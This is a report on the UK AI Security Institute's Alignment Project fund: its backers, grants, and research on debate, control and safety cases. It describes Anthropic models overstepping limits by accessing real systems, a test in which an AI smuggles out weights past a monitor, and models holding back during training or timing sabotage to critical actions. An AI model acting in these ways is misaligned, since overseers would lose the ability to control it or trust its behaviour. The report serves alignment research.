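# The Alignment Project: the UK AI Security Institute's international fund for AI alignment research

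## What the Alignment Project is

The Alignment Project is an international fund for research on AI alignment, the problem of designing AI systems that do not attempt harmful or unintended actions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, runs the fund and finances it with a coalition of other governments, companies, investors and philanthropies. AISI launched it in July 2025 with just over £15 million. In February 2026 AISI named the first 60 projects to receive grants and put the fund's total at £27 million, with OpenAI and Microsoft among several new backers, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

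Individual grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. Recipients work in mathematics, economics and cognitive science as well as computer science, and the fund can add compute credits (prepaid use of cloud computers or AI models) and regular advice from an AISI researcher. The published totals are slightly imprecise. In February, AISI described the £27 million as funding available for alignment research, while the fund's website, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, later listed "over £27 million" awarded to "over 60 projects". An even split of £27 million among 60 projects would be £450,000 each.

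As of December 2026, that first round is still the only one. AISI had promised another for summer 2026, but by August it had written on the fund's website that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026".

### The institute behind the fund

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and launched it at the first AI Safety Summit, held in the UK. AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and describes itself as the first state-backed organisation of its kind. It has hired more than 100 technical staff, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* lists three ways its work is meant to have an effect, none of which is regulation: informing officials about the state of the technology, helping to write international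 standards, and acting as an independent technical partner to AI companies.

Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, announced the institute's present name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government (2025) called the change a "reset". The institute would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, and it gained a team on criminal misuse, working with the Home Office. Kyle's examples all involve people using AI to do harm, whereas alignment concerns the danger that an AI system does something harmful that nobody asked it to do.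 The fund's research questions present that danger as a security matter by referring to risks to "our collective security".

AISI is best known for testing models. Its staff examine the most advanced systems before and after release to find out what these can do in areas such as hacking and biology, and whether their safeguards hold. One set of 50 tasks measures the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. In one of these tasks, the system has to smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) while doing a legitimate job, without a second AI model detecting it. Officials and developers can learn from such tests how dangerous a system is, but not how to make it safe.

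Research on remedies is a separate line of work, and some of it is done outside AISI. The agenda describes "problem books" of open research questions, and grants for people to work on them. AISI had run two grant schemes before the Alignment Project. Its Systemic AI Safety Grants funded 20 projects on the effects of AI on infrastructure and society. Its Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025, offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research on AI safety and security in general. The Alignment Project kept the £50,000 minimum and raised the maximum to £1 million.

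The fund is nevertheless small compared with the rest of the government's spending on the institute. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that ministers promised AISI a further £120 million in October 2026. That increase alone is more than four times the size of the fund.

### Alignment and control

The fund accepts proposals on either of two questions from the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*. The first is how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they may attempt them, which researchers call AI control. The second is how to design systems that "do not attempt to carry out such actions in the first place", which is alignment in the strict sense. The fund's name, read strictly, covers only the second question, but the AI Security Institute also uses "alignment" more broadly in the fund's publicity,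 where it includes systems remaining "under human oversight and control".

Suppose a small firm lets an AI agent pay its bills. The owner requires her approval for payments over £500, allows transfers only to suppliers on a fixed list, and has a second program check each day's transactions. These measures are called control, and they are meant to work whatever the agent is inclined to do. An aligned agent would not try to pay a false invoice or hide a mistake, even if the owner removed the limit and switched off the checks.

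A spending limit holds only until the agent finds a way round it, and a more capable agent will find more ways. Alignment does not, in principle, weaken as agents become more capable, but it is hard to confirm, because an agent that behaves well only while someone is checking looks the same as an honest one. AISI's 2025 agenda makes a similar argument about advanced systems. At the time, AI companies used only minimal control measures, which AISI thought were arguably sufficient for existing models but did not expect to hold against far more capable ones. AISI reasons that once oversight becomes unreliable, the only remaining option is to prevent systems from attempting harm at all. It also states that nobody has a reliable method for this.

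Alignment and control research still support each other. AISI's control team focuses on AI systems that work inside AI companies, where they may have access to sensitive code and infrastructure. Companies increasingly want to use such systems for alignment research, but a system that sabotaged the research could undermine its results. Control methods could make that work safer before anyone has solved alignment.

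Two other terms, scalable oversight and debate, recur in the fund's research priorities. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI on work that people cannot fully check. Developers usually train a model by rewarding good answers, which becomes difficult when an answer is too long or too technical for a person to judge. Debate is one proposed solution, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors.

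A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AISI has sketched one for an imaginary AI agent inside an AI company, to show that the agent would not leak confidential data. The evidence comes from a red team, that is, testers who play the attacker and try to make the agent leak. The argument then depends on three claims:

- The red team has brought out the agent's full ability to steal data.
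- The safeguards work at least as well in real use as they did in the test.
- The company has been cautious in going from test results to a probability of a real leak.

If any of these is false, the conclusion does not follow, however good the test results were. A safety case is useful to a funder because each claim that nobody can yet support is a research problem. AISI uses its sketches to find these claims.

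### How well present methods work

AISI justifies the fund by arguing that today's methods for training and controlling AI are "likely insufficient for the systems of tomorrow". When the fund opened, much of the evidence for this claim came from small experiments. Events in 2026 added evidence from some of the most capable models.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic found that the models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that their surroundings were real, and that they were willing to risk harm to complete a narrow task. The company's pre-release checks had not revealed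 misalignment this severe. Anthropic had already conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that "our models are not perfectly aligned".

The incidents involved both of the fund's questions. A barrier failed, which is a failure of control, and the models' own conduct did not make up for it, which is a failure of alignment. The circumstances were unusual, since the models were doing hacking exercises without the safeguards used on Anthropic's public products. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no aims beyond the assigned task. Newer models did better in a simulation of the worst case, though they still took harmful actions in some runs. The assessment shows that a leading developer with full access to its own models could not predict how they would behave in an unfamiliar setting, but it does not show that current models are generally hostile or out of control.

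AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, made a broader version of this point in a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026. The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. In the passage quoted by the MP Liam Byrne in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), AISI adds that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. AISI runs the fund, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but Anthropic's findings also support it, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults of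 its own products.

### Why fund research outside the companies

Alignment is unsolved, but that alone does not determine who should work on it or who should pay. The large AI companies already employ alignment researchers and have the models. The fund's backers have argued for a separate fund, and OpenAI gave a fairly full version of the argument when it pledged $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) in February 2026.

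*Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, by OpenAI, argues that some alignment research depends on access to the most advanced models and large amounts of computing power. Frontier companies are uniquely placed to do this work, which independent researchers often find difficult. A company can also study safety while it builds and releases a system, and learn from what goes wrong. But OpenAI thinks the companies have no comparative advantage in many other kinds of inquiry, such as conceptual and theoretical work, including ideas too speculative to fit any one organisation's plans. For example, a proof about what a training method can guarantee does not require an unreleased model.

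OpenAI also argues that funding outside research is insurance against the failure of today's dominant methods. Progress in AI may change the alignment problem, and those methods may stop working as systems improve. Research programmes that all rely on them would then fail together. Outside teams that start from different assumptions are less likely to fail at the same time, so their work is worth funding even if most of it produces nothing useful.

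The grants only partly fit this division of labour. One supports economists at Yale and MIT, among others, who study how rules and incentives could shape the behaviour of AI systems, which is the kind of theory universities do well. Another supports physicists and computer scientists at Stanford who want to test a new training method at a meaningful scale, which takes a lot of computing power. The fund offers compute credits because outside researchers lack the companies' computing power.

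Most of OpenAI's argument supports independent research, whoever pays for it. Philanthropies could support the same work, and several do so through this fund. OpenAI's case for AISI in particular is mainly practical. The institute had already assembled a coalition and had a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals, so new money could go straight to projects that had passed scrutiny. Ministers appeal to public trust. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption and argued that alignment research addresses it directly.

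A stricter test for public money is whether the research would have happened without it. AISI's Challenge Fund explicitly set this condition for applicants. OpenAI's share of the funding meets the test, since its grant increased the number of vetted projects the fund could support. The taxpayer's share is much harder to assess, because the answer depends on what universities, companies and philanthropies would otherwise have funded.

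### Timeline

- May 2025: AISI publishes its research agenda, with separate programmes on control and alignment and a plan to draw in outside researchers.
- 30 July 2025: AISI launches the fund with just over £15 million and opens applications, on the date given in the official grant listing, the UK government's *The Alignment Project*.
- February 2026: AISI announces 60 grants and a total of £27 million, and promises a second round for the summer.
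- August 2026: The fund's website lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.
- December 2026: The first round remains the only one.

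## Before July 2025: the AI Security Institute's case for outside alignment research

AISI's two earlier grant schemes covered much more than alignment. In May 2025 its alignment team published a plan to decide spending differently, by starting with an argument that an AI system is safe and identifying what the argument was missing.

### Two earlier grant schemes

Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, announced up to £8.5 million for the Systemic AI Safety Grants at the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. Applications for a first phase worth £4 million opened that October. The government promised the rest of the money for later phases, according to its *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. Only UK-based organisations could apply, though they could bring in foreign partners.

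AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* records over 300 applications, which more than 150 external reviewers cut to 82. An expert panel then assessed these, and AISI chose 20, or roughly one in 15 of the original applications. The chosen projects studied topics such as AI in judicial decisions, safe use of AI in high-hazard industries, and image models that can work out where a photograph was taken. A few were closer to alignment, including one at Oxford on how AI systems should make hard choices.

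The Challenge Fund followed on 5 March 2025 with £5 million. When the fund opened, AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, named alignment and human oversight as two of the main open questions in technical AI safety in the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. The £5 million also had to fund research on misuse and on protecting critical systems, and at the maximum grant of £200,000 it would pay for 25 projects in total. AISI's *Grants* describes an application process in which shortlisted applicants improve their proposals with help from an AISI expert, called a Research Sponsor. The Alignment Project later reused this process.

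| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Money | £4 million, out of £8.5 million announced | £5 million | £15 million |
| Grant per project | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Applicants | UK-based organisations, with foreign partners allowed | Universities and non-profits worldwide | Universities, research bodies, non-profits and companies worldwide |
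| Subject | Effects of AI on society and infrastructure | AI safety and security in general | Alignment and control |

The Alignment Project opened with more money than the £13.5 million announced for the two earlier schemes together, and it covered a narrower subject. It had more money because companies and philanthropies contributed as well as governments. It also allowed more time. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends 6 to 24 months for projects in general, but only 4 to 6 months for those that AISI pays for directly. The longer terms suit the theoretical research that AISI's alignment team wanted, because a new proof can easily take more than six months.

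### Working back from a safety case

The team explained its reasoning in a forum post, *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, a day after AISI published its institute-wide agenda. The post describes a coordination problem in which the usefulness of a piece of alignment research depends on what other people are doing, but the connections between areas are hard to see. Researchers therefore tend to pick problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and may neglect others that a whole approach depends on.

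The team's solution was to first sketch the safety case that a developer could make if a proposed alignment method worked. The team would turn each unsupported claim into a well-defined question in an existing field, such as complexity theory (the study of how much computation problems require). It would then look for experts who did not yet work on alignment and fund them to answer these questions. An expert can often work on such a question without knowing the rest of the safety case, so many people can work in parallel. The team thought the existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists as then worked on alignment.

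One problem that came out of this process, which the team calls "eliciting bad contexts", is how to find the circumstances in which a model would behave maliciously. The AI Security Institute says that stating this problem separately gives researchers who study the inner workings of models a narrower target than understanding an entire network, and lets researchers who design oversight methods carry on with their own part on the assumption that somebody will solve it.

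The team chose to begin with honesty. A deceptive system could hide information that people need to stay safe. An honest one could tell them whether a plan would cause harm, and could help with the rest of alignment research without sabotaging it. Honesty is also easier to define than most other things people want from AI. In its first sketch, the team simply defined a system as honest if its answers are correct. This is stricter than the everyday meaning, since a person can be honest but mistaken, and the team listed a better definition among its open problems.

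### Debate, step by step

The first method the team took apart was debate, which Geoffrey Irving, one of its members, had proposed in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. A basic version works like this:

1. A developer gives a question to two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, who may be copies of the same model.
2. Alice answers it and splits her argument into smaller claims that together would prove the answer.
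3. Bob picks the claim he thinks is false.
4. Alice defends that claim by splitting it again, and the two continue until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to check.
5. A human judge, or a model trained to imitate one, rules on the final claim, and the winner gets the reward.
6. The developer repeats this over many questions, so that training strengthens whatever behaviour wins.

If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one of her claims must be wrong. A good opponent can trace the error to a point where the judge will see it, so Alice does better by telling the truth. The judge never reads the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this shortcut is necessary because an argument that people could follow might be far too long for an AI system to write out, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

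In theory, debate lets a judge with modest resources settle any problem in a class called NEXP, which includes problems with exponentially long solutions that no judge could read. This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that Alice must also answer questions about her earlier statements. The experimental evidence is weaker. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, report that debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but that this benefit had not carried over to experiments with little or no difference in information. Most of the experiments also used simple forms of debate with few rounds of splitting.

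### What an asymptotic guarantee promises

The team wanted to support debate with an "asymptotic guarantee", a proof that a system has some desired property if its training has converged, meaning that training no longer changes the system's behaviour much. For debate, the property is answering correctly in all but a small fraction of cases. The team expected tests of current models to provide too little evidence about future ones, and thought a full mathematical proof of a system's behaviour might be too hard. An asymptotic guarantee is a compromise between the two, since the proof covers what happens after convergence and experiments have to show that training converged.

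Buhl and colleagues applied the idea to an imaginary AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question and let it run for a fixed period, for example 12 hours, after which it returns something like a research paper and they reset the data centre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, perhaps by faking results. The safety case depends on four claims:

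| Claim | What would support it | Main difficulty in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the debaters to play close to their best | A proof that good players are possible with realistic computing power, and evidence that the models are not holding back | No reliable way to show that a model is not holding back |
| Debaters who play well answer correctly in nearly all cases | A proof that debate gives the same result as examining every branch of the argument, and trials of human judges | Arguments with hidden flaws, and judges with consistent biases |
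| The error rate stays below ε once the agent is in use | Continued training on the agent's real work | Only works where a few errors do little damage |
| Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Sabotage through statements that mislead without being false |

The problem of models holding back is called exploration hacking. Suppose Bob knows an effective counterargument but does not want people to learn of it. If he never uses it, training cannot reward it. The developer sees scores stop improving and concludes that training has converged, although Bob is not playing his best. The proof would then be correct but not apply to this system. Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap and describe several possible remedies, none of them yet reliable. One is to keep training Bob while leaving Alice unchanged. If Alice's score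 hardly falls, she was probably not holding back.

The judges' mistakes are a separate difficulty. Random mistakes should cancel out over a long training run, but consistent ones do not, because the debaters learn to exploit them. The sketch predicts that good human judgement will be among the hardest parts of the case to secure.

### Obfuscated arguments

Even with perfect judges, debate fails if one debater can hide a false claim so well that the other cannot find it. Barnes and Christiano described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in *Debate update* in December 2020, after experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges.

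Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with a 100-step argument that holds only if every step is true. Exactly one step is false, but neither Alice nor Bob knows which. Bob knows the conclusion is wrong, but he can only object that there is a mistake somewhere. If he picks a step at random for the judge to check, he exposes the mistake 1% of the time. Alice wins the other 99% of the time, and training rewards her for it.

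If Alice is honest and all 100 steps are true, a dishonest Bob can still make the same objection. The judge checks one step and finds nothing wrong, but that would nearly always happen if Alice were lying too. A judge who started with even odds that Alice was lying would still put the chance at 49.7% after the check. Checking 50 different steps would expose only half of the false arguments, and the judge would have to read half of the argument, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

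Barnes and Christiano give a mathematical example using RSA-2048, a very large number known to have smaller prime factors that nobody has found. A dishonest debater can deny that it has any by claiming that there is no prime factor below some chosen value and that there is none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one is false could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would defeat a real debate, because judges could learn to distrust arguments of that form, but they found no such warning sign in the physics debates.

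Barnes and Christiano also describe a general way to build such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is about 50% likely to be true even if the answer is wrong, assumes it is true and argues that the answer follows. After many repetitions, the argument probably contains several false assumptions, and the debater does not need to know which. They concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is short enough to search for mistakes or robust enough to survive a few of them. The problems that meet either condition are a much smaller set than NEXP.

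*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes new rules under which Bob estimates the probability that each of Alice's claims is true, instead of having to find the flaw. Alice gains only if she can show where his estimates are off. In the example, Bob can give every step a 99% chance of being true and still reject the conclusion, because the chance that 100 independent steps are all true is then only about 37%. Alice does not know which step is false, so she cannot show which estimate is too high or too low, and hiding the flaw no longer helps her.

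But the new rules also let a dishonest Bob reject a true conclusion by giving 99% to each step of a completely true argument. Each estimate is only one percentage point too low, so he loses little. The method therefore needs what researchers call stability, meaning that small changes in the estimates must not change the conclusion. An argument that fails if any one of 100 steps is false is not stable, but a conclusion supported by many independent pieces of evidence can be.

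Buhl and colleagues write that the system gives no answer when a question has no stable argument. This is safe, but the method is of little use if it happens often, and they did not yet know how to show that it would be rare. The new rules prevent a dishonest Alice from winning with an obfuscated argument, but they do not give an honest Alice a way to win with a long and fragile one, which was the other half of the problem Barnes and Christiano raised.

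### Why a small error rate may not be enough

Even if researchers solved all of these problems and proved that a system succeeds with probability 1−ε, it would still sometimes fail. If ε were 0.001, the system would fail about 1,000 times in a million actions. The harm would depend on which actions failed.

If 100 of the million actions are critical, such as approving changes to the software that monitors the system, random failures have only about a 10% chance of affecting any of them. But a capable system that chose when to fail could get all 100 wrong using only 100 of its 1,000 failures, with the same overall error rate. Even a tenfold reduction in ε would leave 100 failures, enough to get every critical action wrong.

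The mathematics behind these guarantees normally treats failures as random. *UK AISI's Alignment Team* recognises this weakness and describes a system that strategically controls its failures as the worst case for safety. Buhl and colleagues address the weakness by assuming that every error is as harmful as the system can make it. They then limit the safety case to low-stakes settings, where serious harm would take many bad actions. For example, if the research agent takes 10,000 actions in one run and ε is 0.001, about ten will be bad on average. If faking a convincing paper took 50 bad actions, ten would be too few. A trained checker would also have to approve the paper in several separate debates before anyone used it.

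This protection depends on each run being isolated. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop the agent from spreading sabotage over many runs, but a capable agent might interfere with the reset, or separate copies might coordinate without communicating. The argument also does not apply where a single action could do serious harm. Buhl and colleagues accept that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not be in low-stakes settings. They hope earlier systems, used under careful conditions, could do some of the research needed to make later ones safe.

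### Objections

A commenter on the team's forum post did not expect debate to succeed, but thought many of the smaller problems were worth solving because other approaches to alignment also need the answers. The commenter had more doubt about the plan to define vague ideas mathematically before using them. "Systematic human error", for instance, could be taken to include nearly every kind of mistake, and defining it would then be about as hard as solving alignment. AI systems might need to learn such ideas from examples or other systems, and researchers might need to study how to do that safely.

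A member of the team replied that it was important for some of the results to be useful without debate. To handle human error, the team member suggested assuming that judges are wrong about some small, unknown share of questions, and designing the debate to detect whether errors of that size could change the answer. If so, the system would report that it was uncertain. The team member admitted that this was still a big assumption about people, though a weaker one than assuming that their mistakes are unbiased.

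Barnes and Christiano's work raises a more basic difficulty. Experts often know things from experience that they cannot break into steps for a layperson to check. An AI system may have the same kind of knowledge, which debate cannot easily confirm. Buhl and colleagues make a similar point about AI research, where a sense of which experiments are worth running may be hard to defend step by step. This seriously limits their proposal, because their hypothetical agent does AI research.

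Safety engineers have objected to the way AI researchers use safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that safety cases in industries such as aviation cover a system from early design until it goes out of use, whereas AI researchers mostly write theirs to justify releasing a finished system. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. If AI researchers don't adopt the methods used in other industries, the long record of safety cases there does not show that theirs will work. Feakins and colleagues also report that Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, has complained that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and said that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead.

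This criticism applies less to the debate sketch than to most safety cases, because the sketch's main evidence concerns how developers train the system rather than how the finished system performs in tests. The sketch also does not claim to show that any real system is safe, and it says its argument "is not strong with current techniques". AISI used it to decide which research to fund, and even a weak safety case can reveal useful questions. The engineers' objection would matter much more if a company relied on a similar argument to release a dangerous system.

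## July 2025: the launch with £15 million and its first backers

On 30 July 2025, less than three months after AISI's alignment team published its research plan, the British government launched a fund to help carry out that plan. Peter Kyle, the science secretary, presented the fund partly as an economic measure. In the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, he argued that it would make AI more reliable and trustworthy, and so help AI deliver growth, better public services and skilled jobs. He also said alignment had been at the heart of AISI's work "since day one", although his February letter about the institute's new name had focused on crime and misuse.

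Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist and one of the inventors of debate, was more worried. He called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" and thought it was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself. He warned that misaligned, highly capable systems could act in ways that people could not control. His argument is mainly about systems more powerful than today's, while Kyle's applies to any AI product that customers do not yet trust.

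A week before the launch, the White House had called for similar funding, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

### Three forms of support

The fund offered grants, computing power and venture capital. Grants were normally limited to £1 million, but AISI told applicants that the coalition might consider larger requests.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, offered up to £5 million in compute credits. John Davies, a managing director at AWS, expected researchers to use the credits for control experiments and stress tests of AI models. Applicants could also ask for dedicated hardware if their work needed it for security or safety reasons. Credits are less flexible than cash because researchers cannot use them to pay salaries. They also probably cost AWS less than their face value, which is normally based on what customers pay.

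The venture capital would come from private investors, who would receive shares in the alignment startups they funded. A forum post from the time, *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals*, put the possible investments at between $100,000 and $2 million. This kind of funding suits a company that sells software for monitoring AI agents much better than a mathematician with a new proof about debate, because the proof has no obvious buyer.

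### The founding backers

The UK government named nine organisations besides AISI as backers and invited others to join by offering any of the three forms of support. It published an amount for only one of the nine, AWS. The Canadian government published its contribution separately.

| Backer | Kind of body | Known contribution | Published amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | British government research body | Grants through DSIT, administration and expert advice | None |
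| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Canadian government body | Grants, paid through CIFAR | Up to C$1 million |
| Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) | Canadian research charity | Administration of the Canadian grants | None of its own |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud computing company | Compute credits | Up to £5 million |
| Anthropic | AI company | Computing resources, according to press reports | None |
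| Schmidt Sciences | Philanthropy | Not specified | None |
| Halcyon Futures | Non-profit linked to an investment fund | Not specified | None |
| Safe AI Fund | Venture capital fund | Probably investment in startups | None |
| UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) | Britain's main public research funder | Not specified | None |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | British public agency for ambitious, high-risk research | Not specified | None |

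The largest gap concerns British public money, because the government did not say how much of the £15 million came from AISI, UKRI or ARIA, which are all public bodies. UKRI may have contributed coordination rather than cash. Charlotte Deane, who heads its engineering and physical sciences council, spoke of "coordinating our efforts" with AISI and did not mention a sum. Nora Ammann, a technical specialist at ARIA, was most interested in mathematically rigorous assurances for advanced AI, which would complement the agency's own research programme.

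In the official announcement, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark welcomed the partnership but did not say what the company would give. Transformer reported that Anthropic would provide computing resources alongside AWS. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reported the same and questioned the fund's independence from its corporate partners. AISI told applicants that it had a compute budget "with AWS and other providers", which fits these reports. By August 2026 AISI was also offering credits for the use of AI models, but it did not name the supplier.

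Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, wanted the fund to attract researchers from other fields. It advertised the call for proposals in *The AI Alignment Project* (2025), which repeated the £15 million total but did not give Schmidt Sciences' share.

Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund both have links to startup investing. Mike McCormick left venture capital to found Halcyon, which began as a non-profit and later added an investment fund, as he told Shaughnessy (2025) in *Mike McCormick*. The Safe AI Fund belongs to Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup programme Y Combinator. It makes first investments of $100,000 in companies working on AI safety and security, according to McKay in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*. The smallest investment in the forum call for startups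 is also $100,000, so Ralston's fund was probably one source of the venture capital.

The same forum call mistakenly listed Google DeepMind as a collaborator. The company was not a backer, although one of the fund's advisers worked there.

### Whether the credits count towards the £15 million

It is unclear from the official documents whether the £15 million includes the AWS credits. If it does, the fund may have had as little as £10 million in cash; otherwise, it was offering up to £20 million in cash and credits together.

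Most of the evidence suggests that the compute credits were on top of the £15 million. AISI told applicants that £15 million was "available for distribution" to successful proposals and described the compute budget separately. A week after the launch, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025), an announcement on CIFAR's website, gave the total as over £15 million and listed the credits among things the fund would provide "in addition".

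The Government of Canada (2025), by contrast, described a £15.9 million investment from a coalition that included AWS. Credits are the only contribution AWS is known to have made, so the Canadian figure may include them. But the Canadian government may also have just listed the fund's backers alongside its total. The British documents deserve more weight because AISI ran the fund and had to tell applicants how much money there was.

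The government also did not explain how it treated the offers of venture capital when calculating the total. Investors normally decide on each company separately, so an offer to invest is not a fixed sum that can easily be added to a total.

Canada's contribution is therefore the only cash in the original total that can be traced to a particular backer. Canada's announcement gives the amount as "$1 million", meaning Canadian dollars, since it also converts the maximum grant of £1 million to $1.8 million. At the exchange rate implied by its figures for the whole fund, the contribution was worth about £550,000, or roughly 3% of the total.

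### How Canada joined without pooling its money

CIFAR spent the Canadian contribution on researchers in Canada, though BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* made it sound like a payment to AISI. Davidson had described the contribution in August 2025 as support "specifically" for Canadian research, and CIFAR announced four projects in February 2026.

The Canadian government founded the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 and divided its research between two organisations. The National Research Council runs projects that the government directs, while CIFAR funds projects that researchers propose. The government gave CIFAR C$27 million for this work, according to CIFAR's *A year of impact for AI safety in Canada* (2026), and CIFAR spent C$2.4 million of it on 12 projects in the first year.

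The four alignment projects belong to the same CIFAR programme (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Two are at the University of Alberta and two at the University of Toronto, and they use game theory, statistics and physics. Each receives C$165,000 (about £90,000) for one year, with computing resources and expert support, and may get a second year. The first year costs C$660,000 in total, and a second year for all four would double that to C$1.32 million. The original C$1 million would therefore cover only two extensions.

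Canadian applicants used AISI's website, like everyone else, but the coalition's rules then allowed a national partner to make its own decisions. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, published by AISI, allowed each funder to score proposals by its own criteria. DSIT wrote its standard grant agreement only for the projects it funded, and other funders could use different terms.

This arrangement makes it easier for a government to take part. Canada did not have to send public money abroad or accept British grant terms, and its researchers could still get help from AISI. The disadvantage is that the coalition cannot give all its money to the best proposals, because Canadian money goes to Canada even if a German proposal is better than the weakest Canadian one.

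It is also unclear how much of Canada's contribution was new money. The four projects are part of CIFAR's existing programme, so the C$1 million may have come from the C$27 million that CIFAR already had. If so, Canada directed more of its safety budget to alignment without increasing that budget. Canada later committed C$50 million to expand its own institute, according to Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*.

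### The advisory board

AISI appointed seven outside advisers to "guide the direction and research focus" of the fund, in the words of the AI Security Institute.

- Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, is one of the pioneers of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.
- Zico Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.
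- Shafi Goldwasser, of the University of California, Berkeley, won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography.
- Andrea Lincoln, of Boston University, is a theoretical computer scientist.
- Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a non-profit that did much of the early work on AI control.
- Sydney Levine, of Google DeepMind, is a cognitive scientist who studies moral judgement.
- Marcelo Mattar, of New York University, works in psychology and neuroscience.

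Goldwasser's work is closely related to AISI's plans. In the 1980s she helped invent interactive proofs, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a much more powerful prover and can still catch it in a false claim. Debate applies a similar idea to AI systems. In their statements for the fund, Goldwasser and Lincoln both endorsed the search for provable guarantees. Lincoln's reason was that an alignment method has to withstand "optimization pressure", meaning that training tends to find and exploit any weakness in the method.

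Levine and Mattar brought some knowledge of human thinking to the board, which matters because debate depends on human judges. None of the seven board members is an economist, although economic theory was one of the fund's research areas.

The board's influence on individual grants was probably limited. Under the application guidance, a panel independent of the Research Sponsors assessed the full proposals and the funders then made the final decisions, with no role for the advisers. In February 2026 the UK government described the project as "led by" the board, but AISI led it, and the board's stated role was still to guide it. All seven advisers were still members then. Among the advisers, Kolter sits on the board of OpenAI, which later became a backer, and Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that later received a grant.

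### How large the fund was for its time

Transformer compared the fund with Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research and Transformer's own main funder. Open Philanthropy had paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year, while the new fund planned to award £15 million, or about $20 million, in one round. Even if the AWS credits made up £5 million of that, the remaining cash would have been slightly more than Open Philanthropy's figure. But the £15 million was a single sum, whereas Open Philanthropy makes grants every year.

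AI companies and philanthropies had set up an earlier joint fund, the AI Safety Fund, in October 2023 with just over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. Its supporters included Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences, which both later backed the Alignment Project. The new fund was about twice as large and also had governments among its backers.

Transformer also pointed to a larger British programme, Safeguarded AI, for which ARIA had announced £59 million, nearly four times as much as the Alignment Project had. Safeguarded AI pursues one approach, mathematical assurance for AI systems, while the Alignment Project had to divide its money among many. At the maximum grant of £1 million, £15 million would pay for only 15 projects.

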